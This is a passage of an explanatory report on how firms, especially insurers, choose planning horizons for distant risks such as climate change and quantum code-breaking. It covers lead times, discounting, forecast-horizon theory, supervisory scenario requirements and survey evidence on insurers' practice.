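Valsorda's change of plan also shows that lead time depends partly on what a firm will pay and what quality it will accept. If the annual cost of a change rises with the square of its speed, making ten units of change in one year costs 100, while making one unit a year for ten years costs 10 in total. A firm that misses the ideal start date may still protect itself, but at a much higher price. The latest start date in the formula is the last date on which the firm could start the fastest measure it can afford. The cheapest plan usually starts well before that date.

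Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has dealt with the long lead time by dividing the work into stages. Its *PQC migration roadmap unveiled* gives organisations until 2028 to find the systems that need upgrading and make a plan, until 2031 to complete the most urgent upgrades, and until 2035 to finish. Each stage is short enough to fit in an ordinary business plan, so managers can start preparing this year for a quantum computer that may be a decade away.

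But knowing the deadline doesn't guarantee a prompt start. As EconoTimes reported, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 24 federal agencies in 2026 and found that none had fully addressed the three preparatory practices it examined. It found gaps in expertise, funding, lists of affected systems and plans for testing.

### Cut-offs, discounting and uncertain dates

A firm may give little weight to a distant loss because its assessment ends too early, because it discounts future money, or because it does not know when the loss will occur. Assessing a longer period does not solve all three problems.

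A cut-off gives full attention to one year and none to the next. A four-year assessment includes a £100 million loss in year 4 and counts the same loss in year 5 as zero. Discounting reduces the loss gradually, because money invested today will grow. At an annual rate *r*, a loss in *t* years is worth today:

loss ÷ (1 + *r*)*ᵗ*

Discounted at 5%, the £100 million loss is worth about £82 million today if it occurs in year 4 and £78 million if in year 5. If it occurs in 30 years, it is worth about £23 million at 5% and £74 million at 1%. The choice of rate therefore changes the present value threefold over 30 years, but neither rate reduces it to zero.

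Suppose that preventing the 30-year loss would cost £40 million today. Paying would be worthwhile for a firm that discounts at 1% but not for one that discounts at 5%. Extending the second firm's assessment to 30 years would not change its decision, because it would still have a better use for the money. If prevention cost £15 million, paying would be worthwhile for both firms, and only a four-year cut-off would stop them. Critics of a firm's short horizon should therefore check whether the firm would act differently if it looked further ahead.

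A threat with an uncertain date may arrive during the current plan, unlike one known to be distant. Suppose that a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in every year, including the next, independently of earlier years. The chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − 0.98*ⁿ*, which gives about 8% over a four-year plan and 45% over 30 years, even though the average wait of 50 years makes the disaster sound like a matter for a later generation of managers.

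A firm can have less reason to wait when a loss could occur in any year than when its date is known. Suppose an insurer can spend £10 million on protection that takes a year to set up and would prevent a £100 million loss. If the loss is certain to occur in year 25, the insurer should keep its money invested until year 24. If the loss instead has a 2% chance of occurring each year, a year's delay saves about £0.5 million in interest but adds an expected loss of about £2 million. The insurer should then start at once, even though the loss is on average 50 years away and the protection takes only one year to set up.

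When the date of a disaster is uncertain, the firm also can't be sure which of the four cases it is in. If protection takes 22 years to build and the annual chance of disaster is 2%, there is a 36% chance that the disaster will come before the protection is ready, even if work starts today. If protection takes one year, that chance is 2%. Shortening the lead time is therefore valuable even when nobody can improve the forecast.

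Discounting and uncertainty can be combined in one calculation. If the £100 million disaster can happen only once and has an annual chance *p*, its expected cost in today's money is:

£100 million × *p* ÷ (*p* + *r*)

With *p* = 2% and *r* = 5%, the expected cost is about £29 million. The first four years account for about £7 million of this, so a firm that stops at year 4 counts roughly a quarter of the total. At a discount rate of 1%, the total rises to £67 million and the first four years account for only £8 million, or about 11%. A firm that makes a short assessment will therefore detect this sort of threat but greatly underestimate how much to spend on it.

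Valsorda applied similar reasoning to quantum computers. He wrote that his colleagues should ask whether they were certain that a code-breaking machine would not exist in 2030, rather than whether they were certain that it would. Even if the machine would most likely never arrive in their lifetimes, he thought the remaining chance was unacceptable to the users who relied on them. This is persuasive for encryption, where the damage could be enormous and the replacements already exist. It doesn't extend to every threat with a 1% chance, because a firm faces many of these and can't afford to protect itself against them all, so it still has to compare the expected loss with the cost of protection.

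For transition risk, *T* runs only to the date when markets reprice the assets, which may come long before the physical damage.

### The forecast horizon

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to study how to run organisations efficiently, have asked how far ahead a firm needs to look before it makes its next decision, and they call the answer the forecast horizon. Period *F* is a forecast horizon if the best decision today stays the same whatever customer demand and other conditions turn out to be after period *F*. The firm may still care about those later conditions, but it doesn't need to know them to make today's decision.

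Modigliani and Hohn (1955), in *Production Planning Over Time and the Nature of the Expectation and Planning*, studied how a factory can meet a known schedule of future deliveries at the lowest cost. It can make goods when customers need them, or make them early and pay to store them. They showed that under certain conditions, especially when storage is expensive compared with production, the best long plan divides into shorter ones. The best schedule for each stretch depends on the deliveries due within it and is essentially independent of those due before or after.

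For example, an ice-cream maker builds up stock in spring, sells it all by September, and would never pay to store ice cream for a whole year. Next summer's demand can affect this April's production only if the company would make some of next summer's ice cream now. The empty freezers in September break that link, so the company can plan this April's production without a forecast for next year. *Further Results on Planning Horizons in the Production Smoothing Problem* calls such a break a "bottleneck" and shows that the length of the horizon depends critically on it. In the original model, the bottleneck exists because stocks can't fall below zero. The later paper shows that a limit on storage space can create one too.

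Later researchers extended the idea to uncertain futures. In *Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons*, Bès and Sethi defined it rigorously, developed the theory of when such horizons exist if the firm discounts future costs, and gave procedures for computing them. In *Forecast and decision horizons in a commodity trading model*, Sethi and Chutani (2024) found conditions under which a trader can make the best purchases and sales for an initial period without knowing prices beyond some later date. Bardhan, Dawande and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Forecast and rolling horizons under demand substitution and production changeovers* that even when later periods do affect today's decision, their influence generally shrinks the further away they are.

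The rule that *A* must be at least *L* + *R* is a simple forecast horizon. If the insurer needs 22 years to build its barrier and will review the question next year, a flood 22 years away can change what it should do today, but one 30 years away can't. If it needs only one year to protect itself, the flood 22 years away doesn't affect today's decision either.

Firms often adapt to a changing climate through a series of adjustments, and they receive new predictions along the way. In a simplified model, the economists Millner and Heyen found that the relative value of short-run and long-run predictions depends on the cost of adjusting. When adjusting is fairly cheap, accurate short-run predictions are much more valuable than long-run ones, according to a research summary from the American Economic Association. This supports relying on short-run predictions for an insurer that can reprice its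 policies every year, but not for one that must help build a barrier.

### When is it worth paying for a longer forecast?

Looking further ahead costs money, and Sethi and Sorger include this cost in their model in *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making*. They studied a common business practice in which a firm forecasts several periods, acts on the first, and then forecasts again. The annual ORSA follows much the same pattern. In Sethi and Sorger's model, a firm can buy facts about the future from an "oracle", one period at a time. In each period, the firm decides how much to buy and then what to do, to minimise the total expected cost of running the business and buying the information.

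In their small example, a factory's demand varies between zero and four units, and forecasts cost more for later periods. The factory starts by buying a forecast for period 1. If demand will be three units, it buys no more forecasts and produces 3.5 units. If demand will be one unit, it also buys a forecast for period 2. If demand in period 2 will be zero, it stops there and produces one unit, but if it will be two, the factory buys a forecast for period 3 before deciding how much to produce. The best horizon is therefore one, two or three periods, depending on what the factory has learned so far. Later, after two periods of high demand, the factory does best to buy no forecast, because it already knows enough to produce at the maximum.

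This is a reason not to use the same three- or five-year limit for every risk. A firm could look briefly at a long list of threats, drop those that can't affect its next decision, and study the rest over a longer period. The insurer might need to forecast the price of roof repairs only through next year, but the sea 23 years ahead.

Sethi and Sorger also proved that a limit to worthwhile forecasting exists under certain conditions. The firm must discount the future, no single period may cost it more than a fixed amount *g*, and forecasts of the distant future must be expensive enough. If *α* is the value today of £1 due in the next period, their result guarantees a limit once the price of forecasting one more period stays above:

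*g* × (1 + *α*) ÷ (1 − *α*)

The reasoning is that a forecast can't save a firm more than the total cost it faces. Suppose the business never costs more than £10 million a year and *α* is 0.95. All its future costs are then worth at most £200 million today, so no forecast can be worth more than that. The formula guarantees a limit on the horizon only when one more year of forecasting costs over £390 million, far more than an insurer would pay for a study of future floods. The best horizon may be much shorter than the guaranteed limit, but the theorem alone doesn't justify stopping after four years. If a single year could bring a ruinous loss, *g* would be larger and the guarantee weaker.

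### Where the theory fails

The model needs probabilities, which nobody has for some threats. Sethi and Sorger acknowledged that it does not apply beyond the point where no probability law is known. They suggested combining it with the older theory of forecast horizons, which sometimes works without settling on one forecast. The firm lists the possible forecasts and checks whether the same decision today is best under all of them. If it is, the firm can act without knowing which forecast is right. But if one possible future contains a ruinous flood that takes 22 years to prepare for and another contains no flood, the best decision today may differ between them. The firm then has to use its own judgement, because the theory doesn't determine the choice. The firm may also have left the worst future off its list.

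Irreversible decisions may have no short forecast horizon. The ice-cream maker can ignore next year because its freezers will be empty by September, but the effects of selling a pension or emitting carbon dioxide last for decades. Without a bottleneck like the empty freezers, later events can continue to affect which decision is best today.

Irreversibility can also favour waiting, because protection can be irreversible too. If the insurer helps to pay for the barrier and the sea then rises less than expected, it can't recover its money. Waiting for better evidence is sensible if it will arrive before the latest start date. Suppose that a survey will settle the question in year 10. An insurer that needs one year to prepare for the flood in year 25 should wait for the result. One that needs 22 years must decide by year 3, seven years before the result. It might still pay for the design and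 planning permission now, which would shorten the remaining lead time without committing it to the whole cost.

The decision-maker in Sethi and Sorger's model minimises only his own expected cost. A short forecast horizon can therefore be right for a firm even when its decisions later cause great harm to others.

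## How did supervisors and insurers extend assessments to decades?

Supervisors kept the detailed assessment that follows the business plan and asked insurers to add a rougher one covering decades. Insurers therefore have to estimate losses in 2050 without a business plan for that year. Some project the whole company forward year by year, and some apply the climate of 2050 to the policies they hold now. Others describe the distant future in words, or estimate what they would lose if investors changed their expectations of that future within the next few years.

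### What supervisors asked for

In 2019 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) asked boards to consider financial risks beyond their standard planning horizons. The request appears in *A strategic approach to managing the financial risks from climate change*, part of supervisory statement SS3/19. The PRA wanted firms to use scenario analysis, which means working out how a described future would affect a firm without predicting that it will happen. One part of the analysis would cover the planning horizon and include figures where appropriate. The other would cover a period "in the order of decades" and include futures such as warming of two degrees or more, with an orderly or disorderly move to a low-carbon economy.

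The PRA described the long assessment as a qualitative exercise to inform strategy, and let firms base it on their current business model, so an insurer could start without first inventing a strategy for 2050. The PRA also told firms to consider whether to take any protective action in advance or only once a scenario began to unfold, a choice that depends on how long the action takes to put in place.

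In its *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021), EIOPA asked national supervisors across the EU to expect similar work from insurers. As examples of suitable horizons for climate change, it gave the next 5 to 10 years for the short term, 30 years for the mid term and 80 years, to the end of the century, for the long term. Even the short term is longer than most business plans. But these were only examples, and EIOPA said only that a horizon of decades "may be appropriate", so an insurer could comply without modelling as far as 2100.

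An insurer with a material exposure was to test at least two long-term scenarios, one in which warming stays below two degrees and one in which it goes higher. The first generally requires faster changes to the economy, while the second brings more physical damage. An insurer that considered climate change immaterial had to explain why. EIOPA warned insurers not to treat the risk as immaterial just because reinsurance currently covers the losses, since a warmer climate could make reinsurance harder to buy.

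EIOPA accepted less precision in the long-term assessment than in the annual one, and less frequent updates if the insurer could show it had taken on no new material exposures. Under the amended Solvency II Directive, insurers with a material exposure to climate risk must analyse long-term scenarios at least every three years. The IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of climate-related risks in the insurance sector* (2025) recommends that the climate scenarios in an ORSA extend beyond the usual planning cycle of three to five years.

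Firms can update the long assessment less often and lose little warning time. The horizon must cover the lead time plus the review interval, so a 30-year assessment repeated every three years can catch threats that take up to 27 years to prepare for, while a four-year assessment repeated every year catches only those that take up to three. The imaginary insurer that needs 22 years to build a tidal barrier would therefore see the flood in time with EIOPA's mid-term horizon, even if it looked only every three years.

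In December 2025, the PRA replaced its 2019 statement with *SS5/25* (2025). The policy statement published with it refers to it by its original number, SS4/25. Milliman's *Supervisory Statement 5/25* (2026), a consultancy's summary, notes that the renumbering did not change the text and counts 140 paragraphs, compared with 32 in the 2019 statement.

In the new statement, the suitable horizon depends on what the firm wants to know. For business strategy, the PRA suggests a medium- to long-term scenario that captures distant developments "that may require action now". The firm should check at least once a year that its latest long-term analysis still serves its purpose, but it need not redo it each time. Scenarios for everyday risk management are usually short, unless the firm's exposures last longer. A strategy scenario describes a plausible central outcome, while scenarios for risk management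 and capital describe severe but plausible ones.

The draft that the PRA (2025) published for consultation in April listed factors a firm should consider when choosing a horizon, including how long it will hold its investments, how long its insurance liabilities take to run off, and how much lead time it would need to adapt its business model.

### Projecting the balance sheet over decades

The most complete method is to simulate an insurer's finances year by year. Actuaries call this dynamic financial analysis, and published versions have generally left out the climate. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (Avanzi, Li and colleagues, 2025) added the climate and applied the method to the Australian insurance market.

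Avanzi and colleagues mainly used four scenarios that are common in climate research, along with Australian data on insured losses, the economy and financial markets. Each scenario combines a story about society with figures for economic growth and emissions. In one, countries become rivals, growth slows and the environment deteriorates. In another, the world grows rich quickly on fossil fuels, which causes severe physical damage but leaves people better able to pay for adaptation.

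The calculation starts with the emissions in a scenario, which climate models turn into projections of the future climate. A second set of models estimates how often floods, bushfires and cyclones will strike and how much damage they will do. After allowing for reinsurance, this gives the claims that insurers must pay. Meanwhile, economic growth and climate damage feed into estimates of investment returns. The results come together in the insurer's surplus, the amount by which its assets exceed its liabilities. In simplified form:

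surplus next year = surplus this year + investment income + premiums − claims − expenses

The computer repeats this for each year of the projection, then reruns the whole projection many times with different random disasters. This produces a range of possible surpluses for each scenario, from which an insurer can estimate its expected return and its risk of a very bad result. In the Australian study, the interaction between economic growth and physical damage strongly affected both. Fast growth can raise investment returns while warming raises claims, so an insurer that modelled only the weather could get the overall result wrong.

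A long projection can also show the effects of global warming and of market cycles, which a short one can't. Natural variations such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, make it hard to detect the effect of global warming over a few years. Avanzi and colleagues cite research that found cycles of about 9 to 11 years in the reinsurance market. A four-year projection covers less than half of such a cycle, so it may include only the years when reinsurance is cheap.

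Projecting over decades is difficult because most of the business in the projection doesn't exist yet. EIOPA recognised that accounting for future business would create new challenges, so it accepted simpler methods and assumptions. Before issuing its opinion, it had reviewed ORSAs and found that insurers rarely considered new business in their climate analyses.

IAIS describes two ways to treat an insurer's balance sheet in an assessment that spans decades. With a static balance sheet, the insurer keeps its portfolio constant and replaces each maturing investment with a similar one. This makes firms easy to compare, but it assumes that an insurer would not respond to 30 years of sea level rise. With a dynamic balance sheet, managers can raise prices, sell assets or leave an area. This is more realistic, but over long periods the result depends largely on these actions, which are very hard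 to predict.

A dynamic projection also helps a supervisor examine the combined effect of insurers' plans. Insurers may all plan to sell their coal shares when the price starts to fall, or to stop covering the same stretch of coast. If the supervisor collects all the plans, it can see that the sales would push the price down further than any one firm expects, or that thousands of households would lose their cover at the same time.

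Avanzi and colleagues warn that the fossil-fuel climate scenario assumes continued growth with no risk of economic collapse, and that none of the scenarios allows for the harm climate change could do to workers' productivity. The scenarios also become outdated. The middle scenario's best estimate was that warming would reach about 1.5 degrees by 2030, but it reached that level by 2023. Avanzi and colleagues' model covers a whole national market, so an individual insurer would need to add details of its own policies.

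An insurer can run a much cruder projection without climate models. One insurer in EIOPA's review increased its loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, by 5% a year for the types of insurance that climate change affects. If the increase compounds and the insurer never raises its prices, a loss ratio that starts at 60% reaches 77% after five years and passes 100% in year 11. A five-year assessment would show falling profits, but only a longer one would show claims exceeding premiums.

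### Applying a future climate to today's portfolio

An insurer can avoid forecasting its own business by applying future climate conditions to its current balance sheet. For the PRA's *General Insurance Stress Test 2019*, insurers took their balance sheets from 31 December 2018, kept their policies and investments constant, and applied the conditions of three later years.

In Scenario A, governments act suddenly and keep warming below two degrees, but the transition is disorderly, and the PRA assumed its effects would occur in 2022. In Scenario B, an orderly transition achieves carbon neutrality by 2050, and insurers face the conditions of that year. In Scenario C, climate policy fails, warming exceeds four degrees, and insurers face the climate of 2100.

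The PRA specified the changes in each hazard. The frequency of major hurricanes in the United States rose by 5% in Scenario A, 20% in Scenario B and 60% in Scenario C. Insurers fed these changes, and those in British floods, freezes and subsidence, into their own models to calculate their average annual loss and the total annual loss that they had a 1% chance of exceeding. They also estimated the fall in the market value of their investments.

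If only the frequency of hurricanes changes, an insurer that currently expects a given hurricane loss once in 100 years should expect it about once in 95 years in Scenario A, once in 83 in Scenario B and once in 63 in Scenario C. The test also assumed stronger winds, so the full effect would be larger. Scenario A includes a small increase, even though 2022 was only a few years away, because the PRA measured the changes against the average climate up to 2010.

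This method needs no assumptions about future sales, and the supervisor can give every firm the same shock. In a letter to insurers' chief executives, *Insurance Stress Test 2019 and Covid-19 stress testing*, PRA directors Gerken and Sweeney (2020) reported that the firms in the 2019 test wrote about three quarters of British general insurance. For many of the firms, it was their first climate stress test. The Bank of England also applied distant climate risks to current balance sheets in its 2021 climate exercise.

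The climate scenarios measure how exposed a firm's current business would be if it could not adapt. They do not predict losses in 2100, because an insurer would have eight decades to raise its prices, move elsewhere or close. The PRA told firms to ignore all such responses, along with new flood defences and changes in land use. It also left out how losses on investments and losses on policies might affect each other, and said it would not use the scenarios to judge whether firms had enough capital.

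These simplifications mostly make the losses look too large, but errors in the underlying models may make them look too small. In the ordinary disaster scenarios of the same test, insurers had to estimate secondary damage, such as inland flooding after a hurricane. Gerken and Sweeney compared the estimates with two recent disasters and found that secondary damage had made up a larger share of the actual losses than insurers assumed. If an insurer's model underestimates today's flooding, raising that estimate by 60% will also give a figure that is too low.

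### One portfolio, two answers

The two methods can give very different results for the same flood. Suppose the imaginary insurer covers 20,000 homes on its coast. A damaging flood has a 5% chance of happening each year and costs an average of £8,000 per home, so the expected damage is £400 per home each year. The insurer charges £500, which leaves £100 for expenses and profit. In 25 years, around 2050, the annual chance of a flood will be 8%.

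If the insurer applies the 2050 climate to its current portfolio, the expected damage rises to £640 per home while the premium stays at £500. The insurer then loses £140 on each home, or £2.8 million a year.

Suppose the flood risk rises by the same amount every year, and the insurer sets each premium at the previous year's expected damage plus £100. By 2050 it charges about £730 and has about £90 per home left after expected claims. Suppose also that half its customers have left by then because of the higher price.

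| | Today | 2050 climate applied today | Projection to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a flood | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Homes insured | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected damage per home | £400 | £640 | £640 |
| Premium per home | £500 | £500 | £730 |
| Left after expected claims, per year | £2.0 million | −£2.8 million | £0.9 million |

The shock and the projection differ by £3.7 million a year even though the flood risk is identical. The shock shows how much the insurer depends on being able to raise its prices. It would give the right answer for 2050 if a law froze premiums at £500 and every customer stayed. In the projection, the insurer stays profitable but shrinks. If customers leave at a steady rate, it has about £33 million left after expected claims over the 25 years, compared with £50 million if the climate doesn't change.

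The projection depends heavily on the guess about how many customers stay. If they all do, the insurer has £1.8 million left in 2050, almost as much as today, and the climate seems to make little difference. The board would learn more from finding out how many people would pay £730 than from improving the flood forecast.

Both methods also report averages, which don't show how much the insurer could lose in a single flood. With 20,000 homes, one flood costs £160 million, which is 80 times what the insurer has left after expected claims in a normal year. The chance of at least one flood in 25 years is about 72% in today's climate and 82% if the risk rises as described. Simulating the projection many times would show how often floods ruin the company and how much reinsurance it would need to survive them.

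### Narratives for the far years

A projection to 2080 would rest on so many guesses of this kind that exact figures would mean little. An insurer can instead use a narrative scenario, which describes a chain of events in words, and ask experienced staff to judge how those events would affect the business. The staff draw on climate and economic research, knowledge of the company, and expert judgement to produce a list of weak points, warning signs and decisions, perhaps with rough figures.

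One insurer in EIOPA's review imagined that storms and floods caused extensive damage in a country where it had a major branch. Voters then elected a government that promised to act on climate change and quickly banned diesel engines from large cities. The insurer examined how this would affect a new product launch. A model of flood damage would not have captured that threat, because it came from voters' reaction to the damage.

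The imaginary coastal insurer might suppose that banks stop offering mortgages on the lowest-lying streets in the 2060s. Buyers then need cash, house prices fall, and some owners stop insuring their homes. Staff can trace which insurance sales the firm would lose and decide what to watch for, such as the first bank to offer only shorter mortgages there. They can also identify any response that would take decades, which is what matters to the board now.

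In *PS25/25* (2025), the policy statement that accompanied SS5/25, the PRA agreed that longer-term analysis should rely more on narratives and less on precise figures. It also changed its description of modelled scenarios from "sophisticated" to "mathematically sophisticated", to make clear that a narrative can be just as valuable. The PRA's earlier draft had suggested that firms first explore a range of narratives to find their risks, then build detailed models only for the material risks they chose to manage rather than avoid.

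EIOPA favoured quantitative analysis more than the PRA did. It let inexperienced insurers begin with a largely qualitative analysis, but expected their quantitative work to improve steadily in scope and sophistication. That makes sense for the next 10 or 20 years, because better data on homes and flood defences can improve estimates for that period. The PRA's approach suits the more distant years better, because an insurer can't use more detailed modelling of the sea to predict whether its customers will still be there.

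A narrative can easily be too vague to affect a decision. EIOPA found that many insurers had described climate change in generic terms without assessing what it would do to them. Narratives are also hard to compare between firms, and staff may prefer a story in which their own company survives.

Simple calculations can make a narrative more rigorous. In a sensitivity analysis, the insurer changes one assumption, such as the share of customers who leave, and sees how much the result changes. A reverse stress test starts from failure and works backwards to what could cause it. If the coastal insurer has fixed costs of £600,000 a year and each home contributes about £90 towards them, it needs about 6,700 homes to break even. Staff can then ask what could reduce the number of customers from 20,000 to that level, and how early they would notice.

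Under the draft statement, every firm would have had to run reverse stress tests for climate risk. Some respondents considered these tests expensive and uninformative, and the final version lets a firm choose sensitivity analysis, reverse stress testing or both. For distant and unlikely events, the PRA accepts figures based largely on judgement.

### A loss in year two from a path that lasts decades

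The methods described so far mostly link distant climate changes to distant losses. The PRA's 2025 policy statement distinguishes the time when a firm loses money, which may be within one to five years, from the climate path behind the loss, which spans several decades. Carney's transition losses work this way because prices fall as soon as investors change their expectations.

To use this method, an insurer chooses a climate path and works out what an asset would earn along it. It then picks a date within its business plan when investors come to expect that path, recalculates the asset's price on that date, and counts the fall in price as the loss.

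Suppose that the coastal insurer owns a seafront building that should bring in £1 million of rent at the end of each year for 30 years, and that investors discount future income at 5% a year. After two years, the remaining 28 years of rent are worth £14.9 million. Investors then conclude from new flood maps that the building will be unusable after another 15 years. Fifteen years of rent are worth £10.4 million, so the insurer loses £4.5 million, or 30% of the building's value, in year 2 of its plan, even though the first missing rent payment would not be due until year 18.

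An ordinary four-year assessment could easily miss this loss, because the tenant pays the full rent in all four years. Extending the assessment to 30 years would show the missing rent, but the insurer might still date the loss too late. The insurer needs both the long period, to estimate what the building will earn, and the short one, to judge when its price could change.

Banks and reinsurers can act on expectations in the same way. If a bank expects a house to flood in year 20, it may refuse a 25-year mortgage on it, and the insurer loses a customer now. Partly for this reason, the PRA kept its request for a long view when insurers pointed out that they make underwriting decisions over much shorter periods. It replied that risks beyond the business plan can still affect short-term decisions.

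The method's weakness is that the insurer has to assume when investors will react, and climate science can't determine whether that will be in year 2 or year 12. The reaction can be late, as it was when analysts kept recommending Peabody's shares while demand for coal fell. The size of the fall in the building's value is uncertain too. If investors believe there is only a 50% chance that the building will become unusable, the loss is about £2.3 million. If the price the insurer paid already reflected that chance, a further change of mind by investors would cost the insurer less than the full £4.5 million.

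The PRA allows an insurer that believes the market underprices climate risks to reflect this in its ORSA and SCR. It relies on the scenarios in the ORSA to cover more of what the SCR misses, and does not require separate capital for climate risk.

### Severe scenarios that fit inside a normal plan

Supervisors have also begun to use scenarios in which the climate events themselves happen soon. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, released its first climate scenarios in 2020, which covered decades, and issued a short-term set in 2025. IAIS says short-term exercises usually last three to five years and describes this as consistent with the NGFS set. An insurer can so run these scenarios with the sales and prices already in its business plan.

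The NGFS fits severe outcomes into such a short period by changing when events happen. In its scenario Disasters and Policy Stagnation, a series of extreme weather events strikes within the period while governments do little more to cut emissions. In Sudden Wake-Up Call, governments and investors abruptly change course after being complacent about climate change, and the costs of the transition are concentrated in a few years.

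Several disasters could strike within a few years even in today's climate. The coastal insurer has a 5% chance of a flood each year, which gives it a 2.3% chance of at least two floods during a five-year plan. At the 8% annual chance expected in 2050, this rises to 5.4%. A long-term scenario focuses on that increase, while a short-term scenario assumes that the two floods happen, and the insurer works out whether it could pay the claims, buy reinsurance after the first flood and stay in business after the second.

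The same approach works for transition risk. In the PRA's 2019 test, the sudden transition in Scenario A came in 2022, within the medium-term planning horizon, while the orderly transition in Scenario B took three decades. An insurer might sell its coal shares gradually over 30 years as their value declined, but it would probably still hold most of them if the transition came in year 2.

Short-term scenarios leave out slow changes because, in five years, the sea will not rise much and few homes will become permanently uninsurable. IAIS therefore recommends medium to long horizons for physical risk, most of which it expects later in the century, and short to medium horizons for transition risk. An insurer that could survive two floods by 2030 might still have too few customers in 2050, and it would need a longer-term method to find that out.

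## Did longer assessments change what insurers found and did?

Most large European insurers now use climate scenarios in their ORSAs, which few insurers did in 2019. But in the countries where supervisors or consultants have reported how far ahead insurers look, most assessments still end after three to five years. There is little published evidence that a longer scenario led an insurer to change its prices, investments or capital.

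### What insurers assessed before 2021

While preparing its 2021 opinion, EIOPA asked supervisors in the 30 countries of the European Economic Area how insurers had covered climate change in their 2019 ORSAs. The supervisors examined the ORSAs of 1,682 insurers, about three quarters of those under Solvency II. At most 13% of these ORSAs referred to climate scenarios. The true share was probably lower, because many countries also counted ORSAs that mentioned or assessed climate risk without running a scenario.

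Supervisors found that 58% of the climate analysis insurers had done was purely descriptive. If all of that analysis came from the same 13% of insurers, fewer than 6% of insurers had quantified any climate risk.

Most of the analyses covered one to five years or did not state a period. One insurer used the longest stated period, 15 years, to estimate how warming of 1.5, 2 and 3 degrees would affect its investments between 2018 and 2033. Another insurer assumed that its claims would rise over eight years to the average for 2016 to 2018, when severe floods had made them unusually high.

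Insurers said they had not done more because they lacked data, the effects were uncertain, and too many factors influenced the result. They also pointed out that climate change is a long-term risk, while an ORSA usually covers three to five years. This argument is circular, because an insurer that leaves out every risk beyond its usual horizon will never find a reason to extend that horizon.

Some insurers looked further ahead outside the ORSA. One of Europe's largest insurance groups used scenarios up to 2040 and described them in other documents. But when supervisors checked annual reports and similar documents from 820 insurers, they found references to climate scenarios in no more than 10%, so insurers had probably not done much scenario work beyond what their ORSAs showed.

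EIOPA cites a survey by the Sustainable Insurance Forum, a network of supervisors, in which 72% of insurers expected climate change to affect their business. But only about 15% to 20% had begun or planned to follow the recommendations of the international task force on climate disclosure, the kind of body Carney had proposed in 2015.

### Why the later survey isn't directly comparable

EIOPA checked again in 2024. According to its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025), most insurers in the exercise now included climate scenarios in their ORSAs and considered both physical and transition risk. Many had quantified the results. The statement doesn't give a percentage for "most".

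The share of insurers using climate scenarios was 13% in the first survey and more than half in the second, but this doesn't establish that use rose, because the surveys covered different groups. The first included about 75% of insurers, while the second included only about 26%, which had about 85% of the market. The second survey therefore left out mainly small firms. Large insurers have more staff and data, and a larger share of them may have been using scenarios all along.

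The difference could be large. Suppose Europe has 100 insurers. The first survey covers 75 of them and finds that no more than 10 use climate scenarios. The second covers 26 of those 75. If all 10 early users are among the 26, then 38% of these larger insurers were already using scenarios in 2019, and the increase among them could be fairly small. "Most" of the 26 could also mean only 14. If none of the other 74 insurers used scenarios, 14% of the whole market would be using them, almost the same share as in the first survey.

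Both cases are extreme, and the real increase was probably larger. EIOPA also reported that the analyses had become deeper and better, which a change of sample alone might not explain. But an insurer's size does seem to matter. Norway's financial supervisor reviewed 31 insurers in 2024 and found that 14, mainly smaller general insurers, had written only very brief assessments of climate risk.

The surveys also collected their information differently. Supervisors read the insurers' documents for the first survey, while insurers answered questions themselves for the second, at least in Latvia. A firm may describe its own work more generously than a supervisor would.

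Even a reliable measure of the increase wouldn't show how much of it EIOPA's opinion caused. EIOPA published practical guidance in 2022, and since August of that year EU law has required insurers to include sustainability risks in their risk management. Insurers could also use the free scenarios the NGFS had published since 2020. Any of these could have encouraged an insurer to start.

### How far ahead insurers look now

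EIOPA's 2025 statement says many insurers still find it difficult to look beyond the usual ORSA horizon, but it doesn't say how many. National reviews are more detailed.

Finanstilsynet, the Norwegian supervisor, expects insurers to assess climate risk over three to five years, 30 years and 80 years. Its *Kartlegging av vurderinga av klimarisiko i forsikringsføretaka si eigenvurdering av risiko* (2024) found that 19 of 31 insurers had climate scenarios in their ORSAs, and most of these scenarios covered three to five years. Only two of the 22 general insurers had put figures on both a short and a long scenario.

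Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reviewed all six of the country's insurers, which had also taken part in EIOPA's 2024 exercise. The bank reports in *Klimata pārmaiņu risku iekļaušana risku un maksātspējas pašu novērtēšanas (ORSA) procesā* (2025) that three had analysed climate scenarios, mostly over three to five years, and only one had analysed a long-term scenario. Practically all the insurers had trouble going beyond the usual horizon, because they lacked data, their models were uncertain and the longer period did not match their business planning. The bank wants insurers to use at least two scenarios longer than ten years, preferably 30 to 50 years.

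The consultancy KPMG says that ORSAs in Finland have so far focused mainly on the next three to five years. It contrasts this with a requirement to look perhaps 30 to 50 years ahead, and warns that an assessment done only for the regulator can be "formally correct but thin from a business perspective".

These reviews cover small markets, and KPMG sells advice on the subject. A Milliman survey in May and June 2025 included larger markets. Its 33 respondents came from the European life insurance industry, including some in Britain, Ireland, Belgium and the Netherlands. They most often named modelling and data as their main challenges, closely followed by the choice of time horizon and the severity of the scenarios. Participation was voluntary, and Milliman warns that the results are probably biased towards firms interested in sustainability. If so, insurers in general may find long horizons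 even harder.

An insurer can avoid running long scenarios by deciding that climate risk is immaterial. If it bases that decision only on the next few years, it won't run the long scenario that might show the risk to be material. EIOPA found that supervisors in countries with similar exposures reported different conclusions about materiality, and suspected that insurers were applying different thresholds, methods or levels of ambition. Two of the six Latvian insurers had called the risk immaterial without explaining why.

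In a review published in December 2025, Ireland's central bank said that insurers should state separately whether climate risk is material over the short, medium and long term. Insurers' analysis of indirect effects remained weak, according to the law firm William Fry's summary, *Central Bank of Ireland Publishes Final Insurance Newsletter for 2025*. The law firm Arthur Cox (2024) reported that the central bank's previous review, of 29 insurers and reinsurers, had found that most were making efforts to follow its climate guidance.

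When Britain's PRA replaced its climate statement in December 2025, it described progress since 2019 as uneven but did not report the time horizons that insurers used. It gave firms until June 2026 to compare their work with the new expectations and plan how to close any gaps. They did not have to close the gaps by then, so the new statement may take several more years to affect insurers' decisions.

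### From a written scenario to a changed decision

An insurer's board may never discuss the company's 30-year scenario, or may discuss it and change nothing. A longer assessment protects the insurer only if it affects what the company charges, whom it insures, what it invests in or how much capital it holds, or if it shows that the company can safely wait.

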